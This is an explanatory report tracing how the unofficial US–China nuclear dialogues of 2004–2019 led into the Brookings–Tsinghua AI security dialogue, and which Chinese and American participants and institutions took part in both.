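# How US–China Unofficial Nuclear Dialogues Carried Over into AI Dialogues

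## Background: the unofficial US–China nuclear dialogues

Between 2004 and 2019, American and Chinese specialists in nuclear weapons met once or twice a year, in Beijing and in Hawaii, to discuss policies their governments rarely discussed officially. The Pentagon paid for the talks, and serving officers and diplomats from both countries attended, but nobody spoke for a government. In October 2019, a few months after the last session in Hawaii, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a similar dialogue on artificial intelligence and national security. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

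### Tracks and deniability

Diplomats classify such meetings by track. In Track I, officials meet on official business. Track II brings together academics, think-tank researchers and former officials. Track 1.5 adds serving officials and military officers who attend in a private capacity, so that nothing they say commits their government. Specialists often disagree about the boundaries between tracks, as Santoro and Gromoll (2020) acknowledge in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*. David Santoro helped organise the nuclear dialogues from the Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, and Robert Gromoll, a State Department official until he retired, attended many of them.

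Unofficial talks appeal to a government because it can disown whatever comes up in them. The other side will treat an idea as an offer if it comes from an ambassador, but not if it comes from a professor. American participants used the nuclear dialogues to float "a few trial balloons", as Roberts (2020) puts it in *Taking Stock*, a collection of papers by two American and two Chinese veterans of the series. Unofficial talks also hold up better when relations sour. *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, argues that officials can then barely meet on any subject without outside pressure derailing the discussion.

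The drawback is that participants cannot make commitments. Lewis Dunn, a former US ambassador who contributed to the Roberts volume, suggests that Track 1.5 explore questions that are not yet ripe for officials, then pass its results to Track I, which can put an "official stamp" on them. But the United States and China held so few official meetings on nuclear weapons in those fifteen years that there was almost no Track I process to receive the results, and Roberts calls the unofficial series "essentially the only game in town."

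### How the series began and who came

Most of what outsiders know about the dialogues comes from the people who ran them. Roberts attended most of the meetings and for a time helped to organise them. He also directed a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Yao Yunzhu, who wrote the main Chinese assessment in *Taking Stock*, is a retired major general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and by 2020 also sat on the academic committee of CISS. *Taking Stock* grew out of a virtual workshop in September 2020 with about a dozen experts from each country. Because people tend to think well of projects they have spent years on, the participants' praise for the dialogues is less reliable than their admissions of failure.

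Before the series began, scientists from the two countries had been discussing arms control since 1988 through the US National Academies and a Chinese counterpart group. From 1998, the State Department also sponsored yearly talks for diplomats and academics in Monterey, California. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories began in 1996 but collapsed in 1998 amid allegations of Chinese spying from a US congressional committee. In 2002 Bates Gill, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, convened an informal roundtable in Beijing where participants discussed nuclear deterrence between the two countries. It went well enough that Gill and others began lobbying for a regular dialogue.

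The George W. Bush administration liked the idea. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defence, wanted each military to "demystify" itself to the other, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a Pentagon body that works on the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, funded the dialogues. According to Roberts, they began without defined objectives, and the organisers mainly wanted to find out what was possible. Santoro and Gromoll, however, describe the main American aim as paving the way for official talks. Much of the later disagreement over whether the dialogues succeeded comes from accepting different accounts of their purpose.

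The dialogues ran as two linked series. The Beijing dialogue met 11 times between April 2004 and 2017, at first every second year and then roughly annually. The Hawaii dialogue met 11 times between 2005 and 2019. DTRA spent about $5 million over the whole period, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. Gill's centre led the American side for the first couple of years, then the Pacific Forum took over. The Naval Postgraduate School convened the sessions in Hawaii. The chief Chinese organiser was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), a think tank affiliated with the PLA. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which has ties to the Foreign Ministry, was also a partner.

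When the meetings were in Beijing, CFISS could take the Americans to see senior generals and a vice foreign minister. The meetings in Hawaii were less formal and drew a larger share of academics, and both delegations arrived jet-lagged.

The first meeting in Beijing had 29 participants. In 2009 the organisers upgraded the Beijing dialogue to Track 1.5, and attendance grew to more than 80. According to Yao, the Chinese side then included officers from the General Staff, the armaments department and the military academies, as well as diplomats, Commerce Ministry officials, scholars, and scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads. The American side included officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and from the Joint Staff, along with retired four-star commanders and people who had negotiated arms treaties with Russia.

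The most valuable participants for the Americans were officers of the Second Artillery, the branch of the PLA that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles and later became the Rocket Force. They did not attend the first few meetings. From the late 2000s they sat against the back wall and seldom spoke. Later they moved to the table and presented papers, retired officers first and then serving ones. Santoro and Gromoll stress that this was unusual because Americans had few other chances to talk to the PLA about anything.

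### How the meetings worked

The ground rules hardly changed. Organisers reminded participants at the outset that they were speaking privately and should not be quoted by name. They kept the press out and agreed on a short news release, and the American organisers published brief summaries afterwards. Delegates knew they still could not speak with complete freedom, and they stayed within limits their governments would tolerate.

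In the early years, participants read out formal papers and took questions. The Chinese came with prepared talking points, especially on Taiwan, and Roberts concedes that Americans also spent time reciting positions that everyone knew. A good deal of the first four or five years went on vocabulary. To Chinese ears "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so an American who proposed to strengthen it caused alarm. "Strategic stability" was worse. Americans meant a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build arms; many Chinese took the phrase to cover the whole distribution of power between the two countries, and suspected a scheme to hold China down. (Other groups attacked the same problem by compiling glossaries.)

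Participants took three to five years to trust each other enough to speak unscripted. Chinese delegates then began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. In 2008 the Americans learned that Beijing had held a high-level review of whether to keep, drop or attach conditions to its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and had decided to keep it.

The organisers also introduced breakout groups and tabletop exercises, in which participants play out an invented crisis. Santoro and Gromoll found that the Chinese participants spoke more freely in both. DTRA paid for analysis between sessions, so that participants could return to a question at the next meeting with some research to draw on. Roberts credits this analysis with much of the progress in the middle years and thinks the failure to keep it up partly explains the later stagnation.

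Above all, many of the same people kept coming. After enough meetings, the regulars could tell when the other side was more nervous or angrier than usual, and over which subject. Santoro and Gromoll compare the dialogue to a canary in a coal mine because it gave early warning of Chinese grievances, such as the one over American missile defences for Japan and South Korea. A drawback of this continuity was that every newcomer needed an introduction to the old arguments, which the regulars had to sit through again.

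### Two versions of the chronology

Yao and Roberts each divide the fifteen years into three phases, but they do not draw the lines in the same places.

Yao divides the dialogues into phases that follow American politics. They were in an "exploring" phase until 2008, with few participants and narrow subjects. They thrived from 2009, when Barack Obama took office and spoke of a world without nuclear weapons, and declined from 2017, when Donald Trump succeeded him and relations "went into free fall."

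Roberts divides the period into phases by topic. In the first, familiarisation, each side explained its policy. The Chinese began by rejecting the American premise that the two countries had a deterrence relationship, and said their own forces existed only to counter other countries' nuclear threats. In the second phase, which Roberts calls exploratory, the discussions became more detailed. American experts explained how inspectors verify arms reductions with Russia, and Hu Side, whom Yao describes as China's top nuclear scientist, gave a substantial briefing on the modernisation of the Chinese arsenal. The group also worked through a possible war over Taiwan. This revealed a dangerous overlap in their assumptions, since each side believed that the decision to escalate would fall on the other and that its own greater stake in the island would make its threats more credible.

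The third phase was an "erosion of forward momentum". The two accounts differ here, as Roberts sees the limits of the process emerging by 2009, the year Yao's golden age begins. By then the group had a long list of mistaken beliefs that each country held about the other, but found that Chinese leaders showed little interest in clearing them up officially. The Chinese were disappointed that American policy did not change in response to anything they said. In 2015, American participants spoke of a closing window of opportunity.

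Roberts's account of the causes fits the dates better. Americans were losing patience, and relations were worsening generally, before Trump took office. But Yao has a point about the meetings themselves, since Chinese hosts had rarely postponed or cancelled a session before 2018, even after American arms sales to Taiwan.

### The arguments that never closed

Three disputes ran through the whole series. The first was over missile defence, meaning systems that detect incoming missiles and shoot them down. The second was over no-first-use, a promise never to use nuclear weapons unless someone else has used them first, which China has made and the United States has not. The third was over mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each country could still strike back with nuclear weapons after suffering a first strike.

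The Chinese saw these as one subject. A country that promises not to use nuclear weapons first needs weapons that can survive a first strike. China's arsenal was small, so few of its weapons would survive, and even a modest missile defence might stop them. American officials repeatedly gave assurances that their defences could not cope with a large attack of the kind Russia or China could launch. Chinese experts replied that this did not address their concern, because China planned no large attack. They were worried about the few missiles left after an American strike, whether nuclear or conventional. They therefore wanted Washington to say that it accepted mutual vulnerability, and to limit its defences accordingly.

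American participants, some of them very senior, readily agreed that vulnerability to China was an "objective fact". They also said that no president could announce it to Congress, to the public, or to allies such as Japan that rely on American nuclear protection. They gave a similar answer on no-first-use, adding that nobody can verify such a pledge. Santoro and Gromoll go further and call the Chinese reasoning muddled. They argue that China would not need a retaliatory force if Washington kept the promise, so Beijing's real purpose was probably to weaken American alliances. This argument is not very convincing, because a state can sensibly want both a promise and insurance in case someone breaks it.

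Some Chinese delegates also questioned whether the pledge would hold if precise conventional weapons were destroying China's nuclear forces. Some even asked whether it covered Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China.

### What the two sides gained, and what they did not

Most of the gains Yao lists are in understanding. The Chinese participants learned the vocabulary of Western strategy, and the Americans learned enough about Chinese thinking to stop questioning whether China's no-first-use policy was sincere, though they still doubted that it would survive an extreme crisis. Most of the Chinese participants came to see that the American refusal to renounce first use did not mean the United States planned to use nuclear weapons first. Yao also believes that the advice reaching both governments improved.

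Roberts lists similar gains and adds some practical ones. The dialogues quickly educated newly appointed officials, trained a younger generation, and left a community of experts in both countries with a shared vocabulary and some habit of cooperation. China's pool of specialists grew, with new institutions and many young people, while in the United States new specialists only replaced those who retired.

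The best evidence that the talks were useful is a misunderstanding they exposed. Chinese participants reasoned that if China destroyed American satellites early in a war, the United States would have to back down, because its conventional forces depend on those satellites. The Americans replied that such an attack would be highly escalatory and could in some circumstances warrant a nuclear response. Santoro and Gromoll report that the Chinese seemed incredulous. Both sides took the interaction of space, cyber and nuclear weapons much more seriously afterwards.

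Some American experts thought that China gained more from the exchange because it heard far more than it disclosed. Santoro and Gromoll agree that China disclosed less, but point out that most of what the Americans said was already in published documents. They argue that the little the Chinese revealed was worth more because China had no comparable public literature.

The dialogues had considerable failures. According to Roberts, they produced no common understanding of the risks to stability or how to reduce them, no shared picture of a future military relationship, and no official dialogue. Dunn complains that the group could not carry insights from one meeting to the next and kept recycling "issues, entreaties, and complaints". The two sides gave parallel briefings on missile defence but never followed them with a joint study. Two years later, *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic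 Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) found little problem-solving outside the occasional tabletop exercise. Delegates explained their positions but did not narrow their differences. Santoro thinks no one can tell whether the meetings nudged the governments towards official talks or were just talking shops.

The dialogues gave the Americans a good account of how Chinese experts thought, but China's nuclear expansion suggests they were a poorer guide to what Chinese leaders would decide. In 2008 Chinese experts told the Americans that party leaders preferred better weapons to many more of them, because a large build-up would conflict with the country's "peaceful rise". Evidence of a very large build-up became public in 2021. China now has an estimated 600 warheads, and *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) cites an expected 1,000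 by 2030. The Americans did have some warning, though. Chinese delegates had said for years that their idea of "enough" would rise along with American defences, and Roberts had noted by 2020 that the old logic was under strain.

### Why the money stopped

In the late summer of 2018, the Chinese side said it could not host that autumn's Beijing session. The Hawaii meeting went ahead in 2019, but for the first time in several years no Rocket Force officers came. When the Chinese did not commit to a Beijing session for the autumn of 2019 either, DTRA suspended the series and gave them until March 2020 to reschedule. They did not, and DTRA formally ended both dialogues that month. Some accounts therefore date the end to 2019 and others to 2020.

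The two sides describe the same events differently. The table draws on Roberts and his Chinese contributors, Yao and Li Bin of Tsinghua University, and on Santoro and Gromoll.

| Issue | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying cause | The talks had lost momentum, and each meeting produced fewer new insights | The Trump administration's combative approach wrecked the wider relationship |
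| No Beijing sessions after 2017 | CFISS did not respond adequately to repeated calls for a new round | New US sanctions on the PLA's armaments department and its head forced the 2018 postponement |
| Fewer senior Chinese participants | Their absence lowered the value of both dialogues | US visas became harder to get, and several participants met harassment at American airports |
| Official talks | Beijing kept refusing them, so Washington had to carry out its threat to stop Track 1.5 | An unrealistic American demand got in the way of a channel that still benefited both sides |

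Roberts adds a more mundane reason: DTRA wanted to spend its limited funds on dialogues with allies and partners.

Much of this is compatible. Sanctions and border checks could well have thinned out the Chinese delegation, making the dialogue less valuable to its funders. Roberts also mentions that the Chinese organisers were finding it harder to get approval to meet in Beijing, which suggests that the obstacle came from above CFISS. The main disagreement is in the last row. Washington had come to see Track 1.5 as a way for Beijing to avoid official talks, while the Chinese thought it valuable whether or not official talks followed.

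### After 2020

Some contact continued. Academics from both countries met in Beijing at Track II level in the autumn of 2019, and there were a few online exchanges during the pandemic. The first substantial revival came in March 2024, when the Pacific Forum took about half a dozen American scholars and former officials to Shanghai for two days of talks. Reuters first reported the talks that June, in *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024). The Chinese delegation consisted of scholars and analysts, several of them former PLA officers. According to Reuters, they were asked whether China might turn to nuclear threats if it were losing a war over Taiwan, and said they were "absolutely convinced" that it could win without them. Santoro, who organised the American side, spoke of frustrations in both delegations.

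Liu Chong, a Chinese participant from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, published an account of the talks, available in English as *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. He blames Washington for the interruption and thinks the old points of consensus are weakening. Liu writes that in earlier rounds, American scholars had said the United States could live with its vulnerability to China, even if it would not say so publicly. In Shanghai, a well-known American scholar said the United States could tolerate a Chinese second strike with a few warheads, but not one with dozens or hundreds, which would be an "existential threat." To the Chinese side, this looked like a retreat, but it might equally reflect how much China's arsenal had grown.

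Other groups have since taken up parts of the work. In July 2025, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom held a Track II dialogue with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, where old disputes came up again in new forms. Chinese participants worried about Golden Dome, Trump's proposed missile shield with interceptors in space. They also said that people in China now regard the existing arsenal as too small even for minimum deterrence, meaning just enough weapons to deter a first strike. Peach reports that the American delegation briefed State Department officials after returning home. NTI and CACDA have run a separate Track II series since 2018 on nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. They met most recently in Beijing in July 2026.

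None of these replaces the DTRA series. The Track 1.5 label is still used, for instance for a meeting of about 40 people that the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society held in August 2026. But *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) describes a general conversation about US–China relations that included business figures. Accounts of the newer nuclear meetings mention scholars and former officials, whereas serving missile officers took part in the old Beijing sessions.

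The United States and China last met formally on arms control in November 2023. On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Ten days earlier, an American team of former officials and NTI staff had met Chinese experts in Beijing for the third round of a dialogue on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a nuclear state checks its own weapons systems for anything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank, and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network were partners, and everyone attended in a personal capacity. According to NTI, the participants spent the two days working on principles for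 such reviews and comparing views on the new risks AI might bring to nuclear weapons.

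## Which institutions and people moved into the AI talks

The nuclear dialogues had begun to cover AI before they ended. In the Roberts volume, Yao lists AI among the subjects the two sides had discussed since 2009, along with missile defence, hypersonic weapons, space and cyber. They also discussed international rules for the military use of such technologies. The American delegation to Beijing in June 2016 included William Carter, from a technology programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), according to the participant list for Pacific Forum's *The Tenth China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2016).

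At the stocktaking workshop in September 2020, Chinese experts asked for more work on how new technologies affect strategic stability. The subject came up again in Shanghai in March 2024, where Liu noted significant disagreements about it. But both delegations accepted that AI and other new technologies could make a crisis escalate faster.

But AI was only one of many items on the agenda, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue did not grow out of those talks. Its funding and most of its founders came from elsewhere.

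### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began

At a webinar in January 2025, two early participants described how the AI dialogue began (transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, 2025). Chris Meserole, who had directed the AI programme at Brookings, dated the idea to about 2018. An AI system had recently beaten the best human players at the board game Go, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. The two governments distrusted each other and had very little contact about AI. Meserole and his colleagues worried that each country would build up its military AI in response to the other, with no channel for explaining what it was doing.

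Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, begins the account in July 2019, when Tsinghua's annual World Peace Forum held a special session on AI. Afterwards Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and proposed a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. The nuclear dialogue had taken longer to start, with almost two years between Gill's roundtable in 2002 and the first Beijing dialogue on nuclear weapons.

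Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman who founded the Minderoo Foundation, one of the dialogue's funders, recalled that it began even earlier, in a conversation with "a very senior leader" whom he did not name. The three accounts are compatible because the idea, the funding and the invitation may have come at different times.

Meserole thought AI differed from nuclear weapons in many ways, but he believed that useful norms on nuclear non-proliferation had formed between two countries first and then spread. He therefore thought it made sense to start with the two countries investing most in AI. Xiao was encouraged by a glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers had published in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. Both drew on nuclear diplomacy in general, but neither mentioned the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues when explaining how the AI talks began, even though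 the last Hawaii meeting had taken place earlier the same year.

Neither institution is among the organisers Roberts names for those dialogues, who also included the Institute for Defense Analyses and the RAND Corporation. But Tsinghua had a link to the nuclear series through Li Bin, who wrote one of the Chinese papers in *Taking Stock*. A participant list from CSIS (2006) shows that he attended a meeting in June 2006 as director of the university's arms control programme. CISS could therefore have found someone with experience of unofficial talks with Americans on its own campus. No such link is known between Brookings and the nuclear series.

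Private organisations funded the AI talks. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) names CISS, Brookings, Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, as the organisers. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute as the funders. The Pentagon's demand that unofficial talks lead to official ones helped to end the nuclear series, and foundations have less reason to insist on this.

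American officers can more easily attend a meeting that the Pentagon pays for. Pacific Forum's *8th U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue* (2014) lists participants from the State Department, the Joint Staff, Strategic Command and Global Strike Command, the last two of which handle American nuclear forces. CISS and Brookings name nobody comparable in their accounts of the AI rounds. The closest is Jackie Kerr, a researcher at the Pentagon's National Defense University.

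### Fourteen rounds

The first three rounds each lasted a day and took place in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and, because of the pandemic, online in October 2020. Fu led the Chinese team in Munich, and John Allen, then president of Brookings, led the American one. CISS's *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020) records that some of the Chinese scholars joined by video.

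Fu and Allen kept the discussions confidential until December 2020, when they published a pair of essays. Allen listed four subjects:

- whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons
- how to keep such weapons proportionate and under human oversight
- whether to restrict the data used to train them
- what part the two countries should play in setting international norms

Fu's essay dealt with civilian casualties, biased training data and the difficulty of combining human and machine judgement, none of which is specific to nuclear weapons. It also reported a Chinese proposal to grade weapons on five levels of automation.

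Brookings says the dialogue meets in neutral countries, and the in-person rounds it has reported since the first one in Beijing have done so. It gives no reason, but meeting in a third country spares Chinese participants the trouble with American visas and airports that recurred throughout the nuclear series. But neither side can take the other to see a general or a vice minister, as CFISS used to do with visiting delegations in Beijing.

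By February 2024 the dialogue had reached its ninth round, held in Munich, where the teams compared definitions of six terms for a glossary. According to CISS (2024), the agenda for the tenth round, in Bali that June, covered more definitions, the AI industry, and the new official US–China talks on AI. CISS (2024) also reported that the participants discussed disinformation and catastrophic risks from advanced AI in Venice in October.

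The twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, dealt partly with vocabulary for AI risks. Each side defined nine terms, which appear in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In Dubai that November, the teams discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what "loss of control" means. They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, according to CISS (2025). That discussion started from Presidents Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

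The fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, again covered loss of control and also covered AI's effects on nuclear and biological security. CISS (2026) counted more than 40 participants, up from just over 30 in Bali, Venice and Dubai. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still gave the total as 14 rounds in June. The two institutions also met in Geneva that month, but CISS (2026) describes this as a meeting between sessions.

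The AI dialogue has therefore met about twice a year, compared with three times every two years for the two nuclear series together. Its agenda has also moved closer to that of the nuclear talks. Its members began by discussing the laws of war and autonomous weapons. By 2025 they were discussing AI in nuclear decisions, and participants in nuclear meetings were discussing AI.

### The Chinese veterans

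The September 2020 workshop is the best starting point for tracing individuals, because Roberts set out to assemble the core participants in the nuclear dialogues and published all their names. The workshop had 12 Chinese and 12 American participants, plus four observers from Roberts's research centre.

The most useful list for the AI talks is the Chinese team roster in CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue. It names 17 people and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified," so any count of nuclear veterans is a minimum. A person on the team may not have attended a given round. Xiao said at the Brookings webinar that CISS draws on more than 20 experts, not all of whom can come every time.

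Liu Chong, whose account of the Shanghai nuclear talks appears in the previous section, is the only person on both lists. Liu directs the institute for international security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Liu joined that think tank in 2008, after two degrees at Tsinghua, and was about 40 in 2024. In March 2024 Liu discussed mutual vulnerability with Americans in Shanghai. In June Liu gave one of the main talks in the Bali session on official AI dialogue, where CISS names Liu as a speaker.

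Liu also belongs to the younger generation that the nuclear dialogues were meant to train. An older colleague, Guo Xiaobing, represented the same think tank at a Beijing session in February 2015, according to Pacific Forum's *The Ninth China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2015). Guo and Liu both took part in the 2020 workshop, but only Liu is on the AI roster.

Li Bin is the second clear case, and had far longer experience of the nuclear talks. Li is a physicist who once directed the arms control division of the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, part of China's nuclear weapons complex. After the 2006 meeting, Li appears again on the lists for a November 2013 session in Beijing (Pacific Forum, 2013) and for Pacific Forum's *9th U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue* (2015) in Hawaii. Li attended the stocktaking workshop in September 2020 and gave a speech at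 the third AI round the following month. CISS calls Li "the Chinese Team Lead" in a photograph caption.

Li Bin is the most direct connection between the two sets of talks, having argued about nuclear weapons with Americans for at least 14 years before leading a Chinese team on AI. Li is not on the 2024 roster, although CISS's staff profile *LI Bin* lists Li as a non-resident fellow. Li may have left the project or may be one of the members who preferred not to be named.

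Wu Riqiang was not at the 2020 workshop but is on the Pacific Forum list for November 2013. By 2024 Wu was a professor of international relations at Tsinghua and a member of the CISS AI team. Wu has also continued to follow nuclear issues, and attended one of the Beijing workshops on fail-safe reviews described in *Pathways to Facilitate Global Fail-Safe*, from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN). Wu counts as a nuclear veteran on the AI team, though CISS does not record Wu speaking at any particular round.

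There is not enough evidence to count Yao Yunzhu as a fourth. The retired general had begun attending nuclear meetings by 2006, but Yao's only known link to the AI talks is a seat on CISS's academic committee, which does not show participation in them. Yao is also not on the 2024 roster.

The roster also includes two retired senior colonels, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, both formerly of the PLA's National Defense University. That university also sent people to the nuclear dialogues, but neither Xu nor Zhang was at the 2020 workshop. None of the 17 people on the roster is a serving officer. The Rocket Force officers, whom the Americans had valued most, have no visible counterparts in the AI talks.

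### The American newcomers

On the American side, the comparison is between the 12 workshop participants and the people who have led or spoken for the Brookings delegation. Six names come up most often:

- **John Allen**, a retired Marine general who had commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, led the team at the start.
- **Colin Kahl**, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, later took over as head of the delegation.
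- **Ryan Hass** directs the China centre at Brookings and worked in government on Xi's last state visit to the United States.
- **David Edelman** runs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
- **Melanie Sisson**, a Brookings fellow, chaired the Venice session on advanced AI and contributed to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper by members of both delegations.
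- **Jacquelyn Schneider**, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, designs the crisis exercises.

None of the six attended the 2020 workshop. Allen and Edelman are also missing from the American participant lists for the June 2016 meeting in Beijing and for Pacific Forum's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* (2013). The evidence that Kahl, Hass, Sisson and Schneider took no part in the nuclear dialogues is weaker, because the workshop was for regulars and would not have included someone who had attended a single session years earlier, perhaps as an official. There is no known evidence that any of the four attended such a session.

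None of the 12 Americans from the workshop appears in the CISS or Brookings accounts of the AI rounds. Those accounts name fewer than a dozen Americans, mostly people who chaired a session or gave a talk, so a veteran of the nuclear talks could have attended without being mentioned. Different staff from the National Defense University in Washington took part in the two sets of talks. Philip Saunders and Justin Anderson attended the nuclear workshop, and Kerr attended the AI talks in Bali.

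| Person | Part in nuclear dialogues | Part in AI dialogues | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Bin | At meetings from 2006 or earlier; 2020 workshop | Led Chinese team at third round, October 2020; not on 2024 roster | CSIS; Roberts; CISS |
| Liu Chong | 2020 workshop; Shanghai, March 2024 | On 2024 roster; spoke in Bali, June 2024 | Roberts; Liu; CISS |
| Wu Riqiang | Beijing, November 2013; a fail-safe workshop | On 2024 roster | Pacific Forum; APLN; CISS |
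| Yao Yunzhu | At meetings from 2006 or earlier; 2020 workshop | None found; affiliated with CISS | CSIS; Roberts |
| Nine other Chinese workshop participants | 2020 workshop | None on 2024 roster | Roberts; CISS |
| Twelve American workshop participants | 2020 workshop | None found | Roberts |
| John Allen | None found | Led US team from 2019 | Fu and Allen |
| Colin Kahl | None found | Later head of US team | Brookings |
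| Ryan Hass | None found | Chaired sessions in Bali and Venice | CISS; CISS |
| David Edelman | None found | Spoke in Bali | CISS |
| Melanie Sisson | None found | Chaired a session in Venice | CISS |
| Jacquelyn Schneider | None found | Designs and runs exercises | Brookings |

Two of the 12 Chinese regulars in the nuclear dialogues can be shown to have taken part in the AI talks, but none of the 12 American regulars can. Including Wu, three veterans of the nuclear dialogues are documented in the AI talks, all of them Chinese.

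The most likely explanation is where people worked. Li already taught at Tsinghua, and Liu had studied there. The regular American participants worked at the Pacific Forum in Honolulu, at Livermore, or at military colleges, and several had retired. Brookings recruited from its own staff and from universities, looking for people who knew about AI, China policy or war games.

Several of its recruits also knew about cyber conflict. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation between Hass and Edelman, mentions Edelman's years in a UN expert group on cybersecurity. Schneider works on cybersecurity, and so does Lu Chuanying, a regular on the Chinese side. If the AI delegations share a professional background, it is at least as much in cyber diplomacy as in nuclear arms control.

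The American newcomers had no history with their Chinese counterparts, though some had nuclear expertise. Kahl's former office at the Pentagon is responsible for nuclear policy, and Roberts had worked on it there as a deputy assistant secretary. But the trust that the nuclear regulars had built over the years could not pass to Americans who had not taken part in those talks. A Chinese veteran of the nuclear talks could recognise an old argument in the AI talks and remember how Americans had answered it, while the American newcomers would have had to read about it or ask a colleague.

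The AI dialogue has had to develop its own core of regular participants, and seems to have done so. By 2026 Hass and Edelman had taken part for seven years, and Xiao since the first round. Meserole thought that the dinners and private conversations at the early meetings had kept the group going through the pandemic, when it could only meet online. According to CISS, six of the seven members of its June 2026 delegation to Geneva had been on the roster two years earlier. Li, Liu and Wu were not in the delegation.

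### Where the nuclear organisers went

The organisations behind the nuclear series mostly kept to their existing subjects. The Pacific Forum revived nuclear talks in Shanghai. CFISS still holds a yearly Track II dialogue on Indo-Pacific security with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit in New York. Their fifteenth meeting was in Guizhou in October 2025, according to the National Committee's *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials* (2025).

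Some individuals also stayed involved. Sun Xiangli, of the academy that designs China's warheads, attended nuclear meetings in 2006 and 2013 and the 2020 workshop. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation, reported that Sun later took part in a strategic stability dialogue it supported in Beijing, alongside a former head of US Strategic Command.

CACDA was the most likely of the old partners to move into AI. Its secretary-general attended the 2006 nuclear meeting, two of its vice presidents attended the 2015 meeting in Hawaii, and it helped Roberts organise the 2020 workshop. It also has a steady American partner in NTI, but their talks are not about AI.

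CACDA and NTI met near Beijing in January 2024 for their first in-person talks on nuclear security since the pandemic (NTI 2024). When they met again in July 2026, the three themes were AI, new types of reactor and international rules. The experts discussed using AI to manage data and detect intruders, and how to fit it into the working habits of people who protect nuclear material (NTI 2026). They discussed AI mainly as a tool for guarding nuclear sites, whereas Brookings and CISS discuss its military uses.

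The second subject is biosecurity, which CACDA and NTI chose when they looked beyond nuclear matters for a technology that worried both countries. More than 20 experts met online in April 2024 to define key terms and compare ways of governing biological research that could also be used to make weapons, according to NTI (2024). A second online meeting, held over two days, followed in January, according to another NTI account.

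NTI holds the fail-safe dialogue, its third with Chinese partners, with the Grandview Institution rather than CACDA. Grandview hosted the first meeting in October 2024, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), and the second a year later. Participants in the second meeting suggested discussing how AI, cyber attacks and space systems might make nuclear systems vulnerable. They also wanted to raise the dialogue to Track 1.5, according to NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), and the Americans were invited to an arms control forum that China's defence ministry would host in 2026. In this respect the fail-safe talks are closer to the old nuclear series than the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is.

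CACDA has no documented AI dialogue of its own with Americans. Its only visible link to the AI talks is Liu Chong, who sits on its council, but CISS lists Liu under Liu's think tank rather than CACDA.

### Carnegie and the other AI dialogues

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has worked with Chinese experts on both nuclear weapons and AI. Li Bin was a senior fellow there and wrote a report on Chinese nuclear thinking with Tong Zhao. Carnegie's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016) lists Yao among the speakers at an event on the report. The report's central point was that Chinese and American experts use different terms and start from different ideas about security, a problem that soon arose in the AI talks as well.

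Carnegie now holds a Track II dialogue with CISS. They met online on 3 April 2025 for two sessions on AI. The first covered cooperation and competition between the two countries, and the second covered the spread of AI to developing countries. The participants agreed on the need to coordinate safety standards and discussed a global mechanism for monitoring the misuse of AI by non-state groups. CISS's *2025 China-U.S. Track II Dialogue* (2025) does not mention AI in its title, so this may be a general dialogue that focused on AI that year.

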